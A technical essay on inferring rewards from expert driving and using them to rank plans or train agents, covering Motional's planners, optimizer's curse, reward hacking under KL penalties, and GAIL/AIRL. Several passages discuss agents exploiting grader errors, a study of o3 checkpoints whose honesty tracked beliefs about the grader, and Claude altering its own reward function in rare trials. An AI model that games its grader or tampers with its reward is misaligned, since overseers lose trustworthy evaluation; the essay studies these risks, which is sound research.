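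The safety filter then checks whether the car could still stop in time if it followed a trajectory for one second and then braked firmly. It assumes all other vehicles brake hard and rejects the trajectory if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. An engineer can read and verify this rule much more easily than the learned scorer.

The scorer is a neural network with about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs are features of each trajectory, such as the time before a possible collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the maximum jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the speed limit. As in the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its score. But here the probabilities add up to 1 over only the listed candidates, so the scorer learns only to distinguish the expert's choice from other trajectories the generator could have proposed.

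The expert's choice must also come from the candidate list, so Phan-Minh and colleagues replaced each human trajectory with the nearest candidate and trained the scorer to score that candidate above the others. When they used the original human trajectories instead, the planner's comfort score in simulation fell from 0.84 to 0.55. When they allowed possibly unsafe candidates to replace the human trajectories, the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent of scenarios. The scorer's quality therefore depends on the generator and the filter during fitting as well as during driving.

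They also used a modified training loss, the focal loss, which gives less weight to choices the model already predicts confidently. The change improved driving in simulation, but it alters what the scores mean. For a choice between two trajectories, this loss is smallest when the model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to an option that drivers take about 91 per cent of the time. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.3 to 0.85. That would matter to somebody who read the gap as a measure of how strongly drivers prefer one trajectory, or who added a hand-written penalty to the scores.

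On 3,000 test scenarios, the planner without its filter collided in 0.3 per cent and tailgated in 1.7 per cent. The filter reduced these figures to 0.1 and 0.6 per cent, with a small loss of comfort and progress. In a short first road test on the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in places where the test rules required it.

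### Changing the generator

Motional's later planner, described in *TreeIRL*, keeps the overall design of DriveIRL but replaces the fixed list of accelerations with a tree search. Each half-second step allows five levels of jerk, so an eight-second plan of 16 steps has 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, possible versions. The search explores the promising ones in 400 iterations, using its own hand-written reward for comfort, speed, clearance and avoiding collisions. It then passes 100 trajectories to the scorer, which Motional fitted to 1,360 hours of expert driving. Motional also trained a network by reinforcement learning, but the version on the road doesn't use it because it made the search too slow and the driving too cautious.

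Motional tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas. One was the tree search alone, which executed the trajectory it ranked highest. The other three combined the IRL scorer with the fixed list, the filtered list, or the tree search.

| Source of candidates | Who chooses | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per uncomfortable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | IRL scorer | 64.3 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
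| Fixed list after safety filter | IRL scorer | 87.9 | 6.76 | 1.05 |
| Tree search | Tree search | 115.8 | 7.68 | 1.40 |
| Tree search | IRL scorer | 268.4 | 17.89 | 2.42 |

These results come close to separating the generator's contribution from the reward's. When an IRL scorer chose the plan, replacing the fixed list of candidates with the tree search cut the rate of safety takeovers by a factor of about 12. Adding the scorer to the tree search cut that rate by a factor of only a little over two, but it cut the rate of jerky driving by a factor of almost five. The inferred reward clearly helped, mostly by choosing the smoothest and most human-like version of a manoeuvre that the search had already found to be reasonable.

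The filter made takeovers much rarer, but it also made the ride less comfortable, and the car drove too slowly more often. These drawbacks show what happens when a list is too narrow. Once the filter has removed the risky trajectories from a fixed list, the remaining ones may all brake too hard, so no scorer can choose a gentle stop.

The comparison has weaknesses. Motional refitted the scorer for the new generator with a somewhat different rule for matching the human's trajectory, and the planners with a fixed list used different software to smooth their output. Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement, and when Motional replayed them in simulation, many would not have ended in a collision. The planners differed much less in simulation than on the road. *TreeIRL* reports a safety gain of about two orders of magnitude over the original planner, but this applies only to some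 failures, such as getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Across all safety takeovers, the gain was about 12-fold. All of these tests were limited to lane-following and speed control, so the scorer's ability to rank lane changes is untested.

Neither planner is a serious test of whether its scores are spaced correctly. DriveIRL scores each trajectory against one forecast of what other road users will do, and TreeIRL uses only the most likely forecast. If an engineer averaged the scores over two forecasts, one in which the car ahead brakes and one in which it doesn't, a scorer that orders outcomes correctly could still choose the wrong trajectory, because the average also depends on the spacing.

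The scorer's form also suits ranking better than training. Maximum jerk is a property of a whole trajectory, so the score doesn't divide into a reward for each step. An engineer could give a learning agent the full score at the end, but the agent would then have to work out which actions affected it.

Other developers also separate proposing plans from choosing among them. *AI Alignment*, an article by the self-driving vehicle company Aurora, describes a "Proposer-Ranker architecture" that begins with a broad set of possible behaviours. Aurora treats clear traffic rules as invariants that every driver must obey, but points out that the traffic code can't determine how quickly to slow down when another vehicle cuts in. A scorer fitted to human driving is well suited to such questions, although Aurora's design doesn't have to use IRL to answer them.

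### Agents that aim for a high evaluation

In Motional's planners, the IRL scores do not affect which trajectories the generator proposes. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues against agents that lack this separation and aim to find plans that a grader will rate highly. The grader could be a person, a learned model or an inferred reward.

*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A child with the second goal benefits from any plan that she overrates. If she finds the gym teacher attractive, for example, this may bias her opinion of plans that involve him. Her judgement would have to be sound for every plan the child could imagine, because a child who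 wants only her approval has a reason to look for plans that she overrates.

Anyone who chooses the option with the highest score faces a mild version of this problem, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will choose the candidate with the largest positive error, which averages about 1.5 with ten candidates, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million. This average grows slowly because the errors are random and rarely extreme. An agent that studies the grader can find a much larger error than random sampling would, by working out where the grader overrates plans the most and building a plan around that.

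Turner accepts that the curse varies in severity. A researcher who compares three projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but is unlikely to suffer a disaster. Turner objects to agents that pursue high evaluations as an end, and to searches for the highest-scoring plan among all possible plans. Turner would instead give an agent values that influence which plans it considers, rather than a score to maximize. An agent that wants diamonds can predict that a plan for tricking its own judgement would produce few diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid that plan.

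Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that a powerful search will find plans its evaluator overrates, but doesn't accept that this rules out such designs. Shah also argues that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safe, because some process has already selected them from an enormous number of possibilities, and the problem has moved to that process. A generator that stays close to plans people have already tried may well be safer, but people will eventually want new ones. If the generator is supposed to draw from a safe subset, someone has to specify that subset and explain why the plans will come from it. If the generator hardly selects at all, the agent probably isn't very capable.

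The road tests support Shah. The car with the fixed list had only a modest number of candidates, and its safety driver still had to take over every mile and a half. The later planner was safer mostly because it had a better generator. Motional could describe a safe subset because the task was narrow, requiring the car only to stay in the lane and leave enough room to brake. An equivalent rule is much harder to state for an agent that makes plans about the world at large.

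Shah also doubts that Turner's alternative avoids the need for accurate evaluation. A child might acquire a slightly wrong value, such as a love of difficult tasks, and keep enrolling in harder courses while getting worse grades. Similarly, an agent that is supposed to value diamonds may learn to value pictures of them if its trainers reward it for putting a picture in front of the camera, believing the diamonds are real. Shah thinks a grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its errors, and that it can examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the finished plan.

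One answer on Turner's side is that trainers have to judge an agent's behaviour correctly only during training. A grader that the agent keeps trying to satisfy must correctly judge every plan the agent ever produces, including those it produces after becoming more capable. Shah replies that becoming more capable can also endanger an agent's values, and that a good grader would reject plans that made the agent more capable without improving the grader to match.

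Shah's defence is strongest for a grader that can investigate, ask for reasons and improve. An inferred reward that is fitted once and then frozen can do none of these. It scores every plan, including plans unlike anything in the demonstrations, without any indication that a score may be meaningless. For such a reward, Turner's concern about strong optimisation seems right, and so does Shah's point that a short list of plans is only as safe as whatever generated it.

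Motional's engineers could test how much the separation matters by using the IRL score as the tree search's reward. The search would then look through billions of possible trajectories for those with the highest scores, including any that the scorer rates too highly by mistake.

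## Using an inferred reward to train an agent

When an inferred reward is used to train an agent, its early scores influence which situations it has to score later, so the plans it scores are no longer independent of it.

### Learning from a bad start

Suppose the station is ten junctions away, with three turns at each junction, and only one sequence of turns leads there. An agent that turns at random finds it about once in 59,049 trips. An inferred reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else correctly ranks successful trips above failed ones, but the agent scores 0 on almost every trip, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A ranking planner avoids this problem because its generator already proposes routes that reach the station.

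Expert demonstrations don't help much when an agent has left the expert's route, since they come from people who know the way. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes a simple remedy that rewards each state by minus its distance to the nearest state in the demonstration. A car three streets off the expert's route scores −3 and a car two streets off scores −2, so even a lost agent gets more reward by heading back. But the rule ignores the order of the states, so a car that never leaves the driver's home, which is on the expert's route, keeps scoring 0, the highest possible score. The paper's second rule therefore requires progress along the demonstration at roughly the expert's speed.

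The distance rule, which rewards staying close to an earlier trip, can teach a beginner to follow the route whether or not the driver wanted to stay close to that trip. But it would be a poor way to rank plans, because it gives a good detour a lower score just for leaving the route.

A reward can also vary a lot in general but hardly at all over the things an agent currently does, which weakens the learning signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in language models, where the policy writes answers and a learned reward model scores them. For example, an agent might choose among three plans with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per plan, the learning signal for a plan is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. If the scores are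 8, 6 and 3, the average is 5.7 and the signal for the best plan is 0.3 × 2.3 = 0.69. Scores of 8, 7.99 and 7.98 rank the plans in the same order, but the signal is 230 times weaker, at 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003.

Multiplying every score by a constant would fix this case, but not one where the reward has to stay within a fixed range and most of that range is used on plans the agent rarely tries. Razin and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean the spread of scores over the agent's own outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

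They also prove, for policies with one adjustable number per output, that training on a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model separated the outputs more clearly. These results are about speed, which matters because real training runs always stop at some point.

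Reward variance depends on both the reward and the policy, so a reward that trains one starting policy quickly may train another very slowly. This is one reason to doubt that a reward learned alongside one policy will train a new policy.

### Credit for single steps

The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which actions earned a final score. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues that this problem becomes more important as tasks get longer, rewards arrive later and outcomes depend more on chance. If a trip succeeds by luck, the last action may have had no effect on the result, but a learner that receives only the final score may still reinforce it. The paper replaces the original reward with a per-step reward that reflects each action's causal effect, and shows that the optimal policy stays the same.

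In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) infer a reward for each state from the numerical scores an expert gives to whole trajectories. The expert doesn't have to be good at performing the task, the trajectories can be bad, and the method doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics that produced them.

Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). They also assume that the expert's score is roughly the discounted sum of these rewards along the trajectory:

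v(τ) = Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) = w·ψ(τ)

Here ψ(τ) lists the discounted total of each feature. The same weights w appear in the score for the trip and in the reward for a single state, so we can estimate them by ordinary linear regression of the scores on the feature totals, then use them to calculate the reward at each step.

Suppose γ = 1, and the expert gives −10 to a ten-minute trip without tolls and −9 to a six-minute trip with one toll. The first score implies a reward of −1 per minute, and the second then implies a reward of −3 per toll. An engineer can give a learning agent −1 for each minute as it passes and −3 at the tollbooth, instead of a single −9 at the station.

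The method needs at least as many independent trajectories as there are features. With fewer, Burchfiel and colleagues use a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, which favors explanations with few features. The method also can't split a score like Motional's, which depends on maximum jerk, or a human judge's low score for one frightening moment.

Burchfiel and colleagues prove a limit on regret, which is how much a policy can lose by being optimal for the inferred reward instead of the true one. If the expert's scores are wrong by at most δ and the regression misses them by at most ε, the regret is at most 2(δ + ε). This resembles the limit for ranking, but it has a demanding condition. The average feature totals of both the truly optimal policy and the policy optimal for the inferred reward must lie within the convex hull of the scored trajectories, meaning that each is a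 weighted average of feature totals the expert has already scored.

An engineer can check the second policy only after finding it, and can't check the first directly without the true reward. The possible error grows outside the hull. For a policy with five times the feature totals of a scored trip, the limit on the scoring error can be five times as large. If the policy takes a ferry and no scored trip included one, the regression has no information about the ferry's weight. Generating trajectories that fill such gaps and having the expert score them would help, but Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with specified feature totals is strongly NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

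Burchfiel and colleagues tested the method on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with hand-labelled rewards from 10 for road to −10 for trees. A simulated expert scored trajectories by adding up these rewards, sometimes with noise. They then computed the optimal policy for the inferred reward and divided that policy's value under the true reward by the best possible value. This ratio was above 0.8 with 30 random trajectories and scores rounded to five levels, and above 0.88 with about 63,000 image features and 30 noise-free scores. The method also did well when they inferred the reward on one half of the image and tested it on the other half, where the dynamics were different.

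These figures make the results look slightly better than they are, because Burchfiel and colleagues first shifted the rewards so that the worst terrain counted as zero. On that scale, a policy that stayed on grass would score about 0.55 relative to one that stayed on road. The simulated expert also satisfied the assumption that scores are sums of step rewards, which a person might not. Still, random trajectories usually cover more of the places a beginner visits than expert demonstrations do. The experiment is good evidence that scores for bad attempts can produce a reward whose optimal policy is nearly right, but it doesn't show that an agent learning by trial and error would find that policy.

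### Rewarding a means as an end

Step rewards help a learner, but giving them for reaching useful intermediate states can badly misalign the agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in a world with three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with zero reward before it reaches a middle state with a reward of −1. From there it can move on to a goal with a large reward, then returns to the common state. The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the goal.

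Suppose it takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state and the goal is worth 200. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 199, or about 1.95 per step. Now suppose an inferred reward is correct everywhere except in the middle state, where it is 10 instead of −1. Under this reward, a full round earns 210, or about 2.06 per step, but staying in the middle state earns 10 per step. An agent trained on this reward will learn to stay there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

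The same inferred reward would still rank plans correctly if every candidate passed through the middle state once on its way to the goal, because the error would add 11 to every score. Potential-based shaping would also be harmless, because its terms cancel, but here the agent collects the bonus again on each step.

Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed proportion of value into the reward has this effect once the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit. They also explain how a learning method could make this mistake. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour tends to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A standard method assumes that the person only adds up the rewards within each clip, so it assigns a high reward to the promising position itself.

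If each clip contains a single transition and the comparisons link all the states, the inferred reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value. Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons of partial trajectories can reveal every reward therefore depends on people judging only what is in the clip. The three-state world is an extreme case, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. But it shows that rewarding useful steps can make an agent behave worse than a person would.

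### How training finds a rare error

An inferred reward can be almost always accurate for typical behaviour and still train a terrible agent. Suppose an agent can produce four plans for getting to the station. Plan D is a short cut across a railway line that looks quick but that no demonstrator tried.

| Plan | True value | Inferred score | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.3 |
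| B | 5 | 6 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.2999 |
| D | −20 | 12 | 0.0001 |

The inferred reward does very well on plans drawn from the starting policy. It ranks 99.97 per cent of pairs of different plans correctly, its correlation with the true value is 0.98, and its average error is 0.70. The reward overrates plan D by 32, but this adds only 0.0032 to the average error. A test of ranking accuracy on plans drawn from this policy would be very unlikely to reveal the overrating.

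An engineer can use this reward to rank plans by drawing 16 from the starting policy and choosing the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-16. This method picks D whenever D is among the 16, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16 per cent.

The engineer can also train the policy on the reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The agent then maximises

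average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities have changed, and β sets the price of changing them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative of this objective to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the starting probability of a plan, its new probability is proportional to

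p × exp(score/β).

With β = 1, the four products are about 894, 161, 6 and 16, so D's share is 16 out of 1,078, or 1.5 per cent. A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started.

| Use of the reward | Probability of D | Average inferred score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.01% | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.16% | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Training, β = 1 | 1.5% | 7.7 | 7.1 |
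| Training, β = 0.5 | 49% | 9.9 | −5.8 |
| Training, β = 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 12.0 | −20.0 |

Best-of-N, where N is the number of plans drawn, can make a plan at most N times more likely. Training multiplies the odds of D relative to A by exp(4/β), because D's inferred score is higher by 4. This factor is about 55 at β = 1, 3,000 at β = 0.5 and 8.9 million at β = 0.25. Plan A starts out 3,000 times more likely than D, so the two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.5. An engineer who monitored only the inferred score would see it improve with each reduction in β, with no sign that the true value had collapsed.

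Best-of-N selection is also unsafe when N is very large, because it is then likely to pick D. With 10,000 plans it picks D about 63 per cent of the time, and with 100,000 almost always.

The formula describes a learner that has found the exact optimum. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates this optimum for language models by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each prompt. An answer missing from the sample can't gain weight, and a plan as rare as D would be missing from about 44 per cent of such samples. Real training has a similar limitation at first, because an agent can't learn that D scores well until it tries D or something like it. But an agent that follows the starting policy tries D about once in 10,000 plans, and each high score makes another attempt more likely.

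The example shows why a low average error on the data doesn't guarantee low regret. If the average error is ε, the error on a plan that makes up a fraction p of the data can be as large as ε/p. But if every possible plan has a probability of at least p in the data, no error exceeds ε/p, so a policy that maximises the inferred reward has a regret of at most 2ε/p. With p = 0.0001, keeping this bound below 1 requires an average error below 0.00005.

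No realistic set of driving data covers every possible plan, so a guarantee needs another assumption that connects the rewards of unfamiliar plans to those of familiar ones. Burchfiel and colleagues' method, for example, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Without such an assumption, the engineer has to keep the agent close to what the data cover.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition of reward hacking from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Applied to an inferred reward, the definition requires that the reward correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and that the policy optimised for it earn less true reward than the starting policy did. The four plans meet this definition at β = 0.5. In a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, the trained policy makes cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps, which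 human drivers hardly ever do. The paper proves a lower limit on the improvement in true reward for policies that avoid situations the starting policy never reaches, so its method penalises changes in how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there.

How well a KL penalty works depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if very large errors are sufficiently rare (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true value. If large errors are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can earn arbitrarily high inferred reward while doing no better than the starting policy. The language reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but a reward fitted to a few expert drivers could have quite different errors on plans that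 no expert would consider.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

An agent trained on an inferred reward may not pursue that reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded actions, at least in policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to make those actions more likely. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network was recognising rubbish and controlling an arm when the reward arrived, so the update strengthens those computations. It would strengthen a desire for button presses only if the robot was already acting on thoughts about the button.

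Turner also argues that a reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", whereas a utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. On this view, designers should choose rewards for the habits they build in the agent, and stop looking for a function that would be safe to maximise. An IRL method describes what a driver prefers, but if Turner is right, the accuracy of that description doesn't determine how well it will work as a training signal.

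Some of the evidence above supports this. Potential-based shaping can change how fast an agent learns without changing which policies are best, and the distance rule can teach a beginner even though it misdescribes what the expert wants. *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) had already distinguished a policy's goal from the reward used to train it. Its example is a hypothetical agent trained to reach the exits of mazes in which every exit door is red. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects, the agent might look for the doors or skilfully find the red objects. The training reward can't determine which it will do, because both policies would earn full reward in the original mazes.

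Critics replied to Turner in the comments on the essay. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, distinguished the target of the learning algorithm from the goal of the policy it produces. The algorithm searches for policies with high reward, even if no such policy has reward as its goal. Ngo also pointed out that rewarding an agent for lying will usually make it less honest, even if nobody knows exactly how rewards turn into thoughts.

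Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a stronger objection. Whenever reward and task completion differ, an agent that understands its situation well can get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Christiano therefore expects gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, to favour policies that aim for reward over time. Turner and others replied that training reinforces only what an agent tries, so an agent that already cares about clearing up rubbish and understands how training works may avoid experiments that would change what it cares about. Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration would preserve what an agent cares about unless the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

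Newer evidence has strengthened Christiano's side for language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Later checkpoints followed the grader more, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

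In two further tests, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method measures how beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, so it can't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Turner has since given up one of the original arguments. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* explains that the 2022 essay assumed an agent would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already think about it, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022 but maintains the essay's main claims, citing an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. *The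 behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that reward-seekers and agents with trained habits can both behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours, so good performance in training doesn't show which kind of agent it has produced.

Turner is right that training an agent on a reward doesn't by itself make that reward the agent's goal. But the claim that reward doesn't express relative goodness is too strong if it means that the relative sizes of rewards don't matter. In the three-plan example, the learning signal was each plan's score compared with the average, so relative scores determined which plans became more likely. The four-plan calculation also requires no assumption about what the agent wants.

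The agent's motivation matters more after training. An agent that acts from trained habits is likely to repeat the behavior that errors in the inferred reward reinforced during training. An agent that tries to satisfy its grader could also exploit errors it never met in training, if it can work out what the grader would score highly.

### The value function and the planner

Many agents plan ahead instead of reacting directly to each situation. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, points out that such an agent normally judges a plan by its learned value function, not by the reward function itself. One common method of learning this function shifts the value of a state s after each move towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The value function gradually comes to reflect the reward in states the agent has visited, but elsewhere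 it is a guess based on states that seem similar.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but the person expects addiction to be bad and never tries it. The person acts on a learned value function, and the drug's reward can't correct that function because the person never receives it. This is a good outcome from the person's point of view. But an agent that avoids experiences in the same way may never learn what its programmer designed the reward to teach.

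The gap between the reward and the agent's value function can protect the agent from a faulty inferred reward. If a planning agent has learned that railway lines are dangerous, it may give plan D a low value and never discover that the reward scores D at 12. The gap can also stop a correct reward from preventing a mistake. If the reward gives D its true score of −20 but the value function does not yet reflect the danger of railway lines, the agent may drive across one. The reward corrects the value function only afterwards, when a train may already have hit the car.

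Byrnes therefore asks why anyone who had written exactly the right objective as working code would use it as a training reward. They could put it straight into the planner without reinforcement learning, which avoids the risk that the agent learns a slightly different objective. The question is awkward for IRL because an inferred reward is already working code. Google Maps does what Byrnes suggests by searching over its stored rewards without training an agent.

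Training still has practical advantages over planning. A planner has to predict the effects of its actions, and there may be no good enough model of the dynamics on ice or in heavy traffic. A long search may also take too long in a moving car, while a trained policy can react at once. Even with a perfect objective, a planner usually has to stop its search before the end of the task and estimate the value of the last state it reached, and that estimate may have to be learned.

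None of these advantages makes the objective more accurate. If the inferred reward is wrong about the railway line, a planner that searches widely enough will find the short cut on its first trip, while a learner may find it after thousands. When an engineer has a reliable model of the dynamics and enough time to search, planning on the inferred reward is the simpler choice. Its mistakes are also easier to trace, because the engineer can look up the score that made the planner choose a route.

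<!-- Editor's note: the theorem of Fluri, Lang and co-authors is left out because the research tool marked their paper "not to be used". The passage on average error and regret is worked from the four-plan example instead. -->

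## Why a reward learned alongside one policy may fail to train another

Many IRL methods train an agent while they are still inferring the reward, because they need its behaviour to compare with the expert's. They produce both a reward function and a co-trained policy. That policy learned from a long series of changing rewards, so even if it performs well, the final reward alone may not be enough to train another agent to do the whole task.

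The retraining test checks whether an inferred reward can train a new policy. An engineer freezes the reward, trains a freshly initialised policy on it, and judges that policy by the true reward or another independent standard. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that a method has learned a policy rather than a reward if the only good policy it produces is the one trained alongside the reward. They trace the test to a 2018 paper on Atari games by Ibarz and co-workers.

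### A reward that vanishes when the policy succeeds

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, describe IRL as a game over the quantity

J(π_E, f) − J(π, f).

Here J is the average return, π_E is the expert's policy, π is the learner's policy and f is a candidate reward. One player chooses f to maximize the expert's margin over the learner, and the other changes π to close it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which looks for the widest margin in every round, is an early example.

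*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a neural network called a discriminator for the first side. The discriminator takes a state and an action as input and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert. The method, GAIL, rewards the policy for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The idea comes from image generation, where one network learns to produce pictures that another network can't distinguish from real photographs.

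A short calculation gives the best possible discriminator. Let p_E be the share of the expert's data that a particular state-action pair makes up, and p_π its share of the policy's data. With equal amounts of data from each, training the discriminator maximises, for every pair,

p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is p_E/D − p_π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero and rearranging gives

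D = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

If the policy matches the expert, p_π equals p_E and D is one half everywhere. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D) in the notation used here, is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every action in every state. Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, but the result is the same.

Take as the expert the earlier driver who chooses the high street 80 per cent of the time and otherwise the ring road. The discriminator's reward for each turn depends on what the policy currently does:

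| Policy's chance of taking the high street | Reward for the high street | Reward for the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% (same as the expert) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 1.61 |

These rewards correct the current policy, pushing it towards the high street if it uses that route too little and away if it uses it too much. In the last row, the ring road has a much higher reward even though the expert prefers the high street. When the policy matches the expert, there is nothing left to correct, so a new agent trained on the final rewards would not learn which turn to take.

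A constant reward can even teach harmful behavior. If every step earns 0.69, an agent that can choose when to finish would learn never to finish, like a route planner that keeps circling a loop of streets with positive rewards.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude from this flatness that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. Ho and Ermon wanted to imitate an expert without the heavy computation of classical IRL. They did not intend the discriminator to serve as a reward, and asked why imitation should require learning one at all. In their harder simulated-robot tasks, GAIL's policies almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance.

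In practice, the policy never matches the expert exactly, so the discriminator never becomes perfectly flat. Its output still reflects small differences between the expert and one nearly finished policy. In states that neither of them visits, p_E and p_π are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the training data don't constrain D. The network still outputs some number in those states, and a new policy may visit many of them early in its training.

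### How AIRL keeps the signal from going flat

Fu and colleagues changed the form of the discriminator so that a useful reward would remain at the end. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds in the probability π(a|s) that the current policy gives to each action:

D = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

Only f is learned. When the policy matches the expert, D must again be one half, which now requires exp(f) to equal π(a|s). So f is then the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. At the junction above, it gives the same rewards as Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero, about −0.22 for the high street and −1.61 for the ring road. Although the discriminator outputs one half for both roads, f still differs between them, and an agent that maximised f plus the usual entropy bonus would reproduce the 80–20 split.

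This reward is the expert's advantage function. Fu and colleagues consider it valid for the original environment but too closely tied to that environment's dynamics, so they also developed a version that separates a reward for each state from a shaping term.

AIRL therefore solves the flatness problem in theory, provided that the policy and the discriminator both reach their optimum, but it doesn't solve the problem of unvisited states. If neither the expert nor the recent policy enters a street, the data determine neither f nor GAIL's D there.

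### Solving each reward or taking small steps

Sapora and colleagues distinguish two ways of playing the game, using terms from *Of Moments and Matching* (2021). A dual method chooses a reward, solves the reinforcement-learning problem for it, compares the resulting policy with the expert, then adjusts the reward. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method works this way. A primal method improves the policy gradually as the reward changes, in practice by alternating small updates to the two. GAIL, for example, makes one gradient update to the discriminator and one small update to the policy in every round.

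Small steps save a great deal of computation. In Sapora and colleagues' experiments, the experts trained for 50 million steps and the IRL runs had 2,441 rounds. A dual method that trained for 50 million steps in every round would need about 122 billion steps in total.

Methods that save computation by not training a policy to completion in each round leave the reward less tested, whereas a dual method does this training on the current reward every time. If a dual method stops because its policy matches the expert, the engineer already has evidence that the reward can produce such a policy. Each round that starts from scratch also tests whether the reward can train a new policy.

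A primal method provides no such evidence. *Of Moments and Matching* proves that, after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence scores within a small margin δ of the expert under every reward in the allowed class, and the procedure in the proof returns that policy. The rewards are used only to test the policies during training, and the proof does not establish what a new agent would learn from any one of them.

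Suppose a driving policy often steers a car onto the pavement early in training. The discriminator learns to penalise this, and the policy stops doing it. A thousand rounds later, the discriminator's recent data contain no pavement driving, so its updates may have weakened the penalty. The original policy still avoids the pavement because of what it learned earlier. But a new agent that starts by steering at random will soon reach the pavement, and the final reward may no longer penalise driving there.

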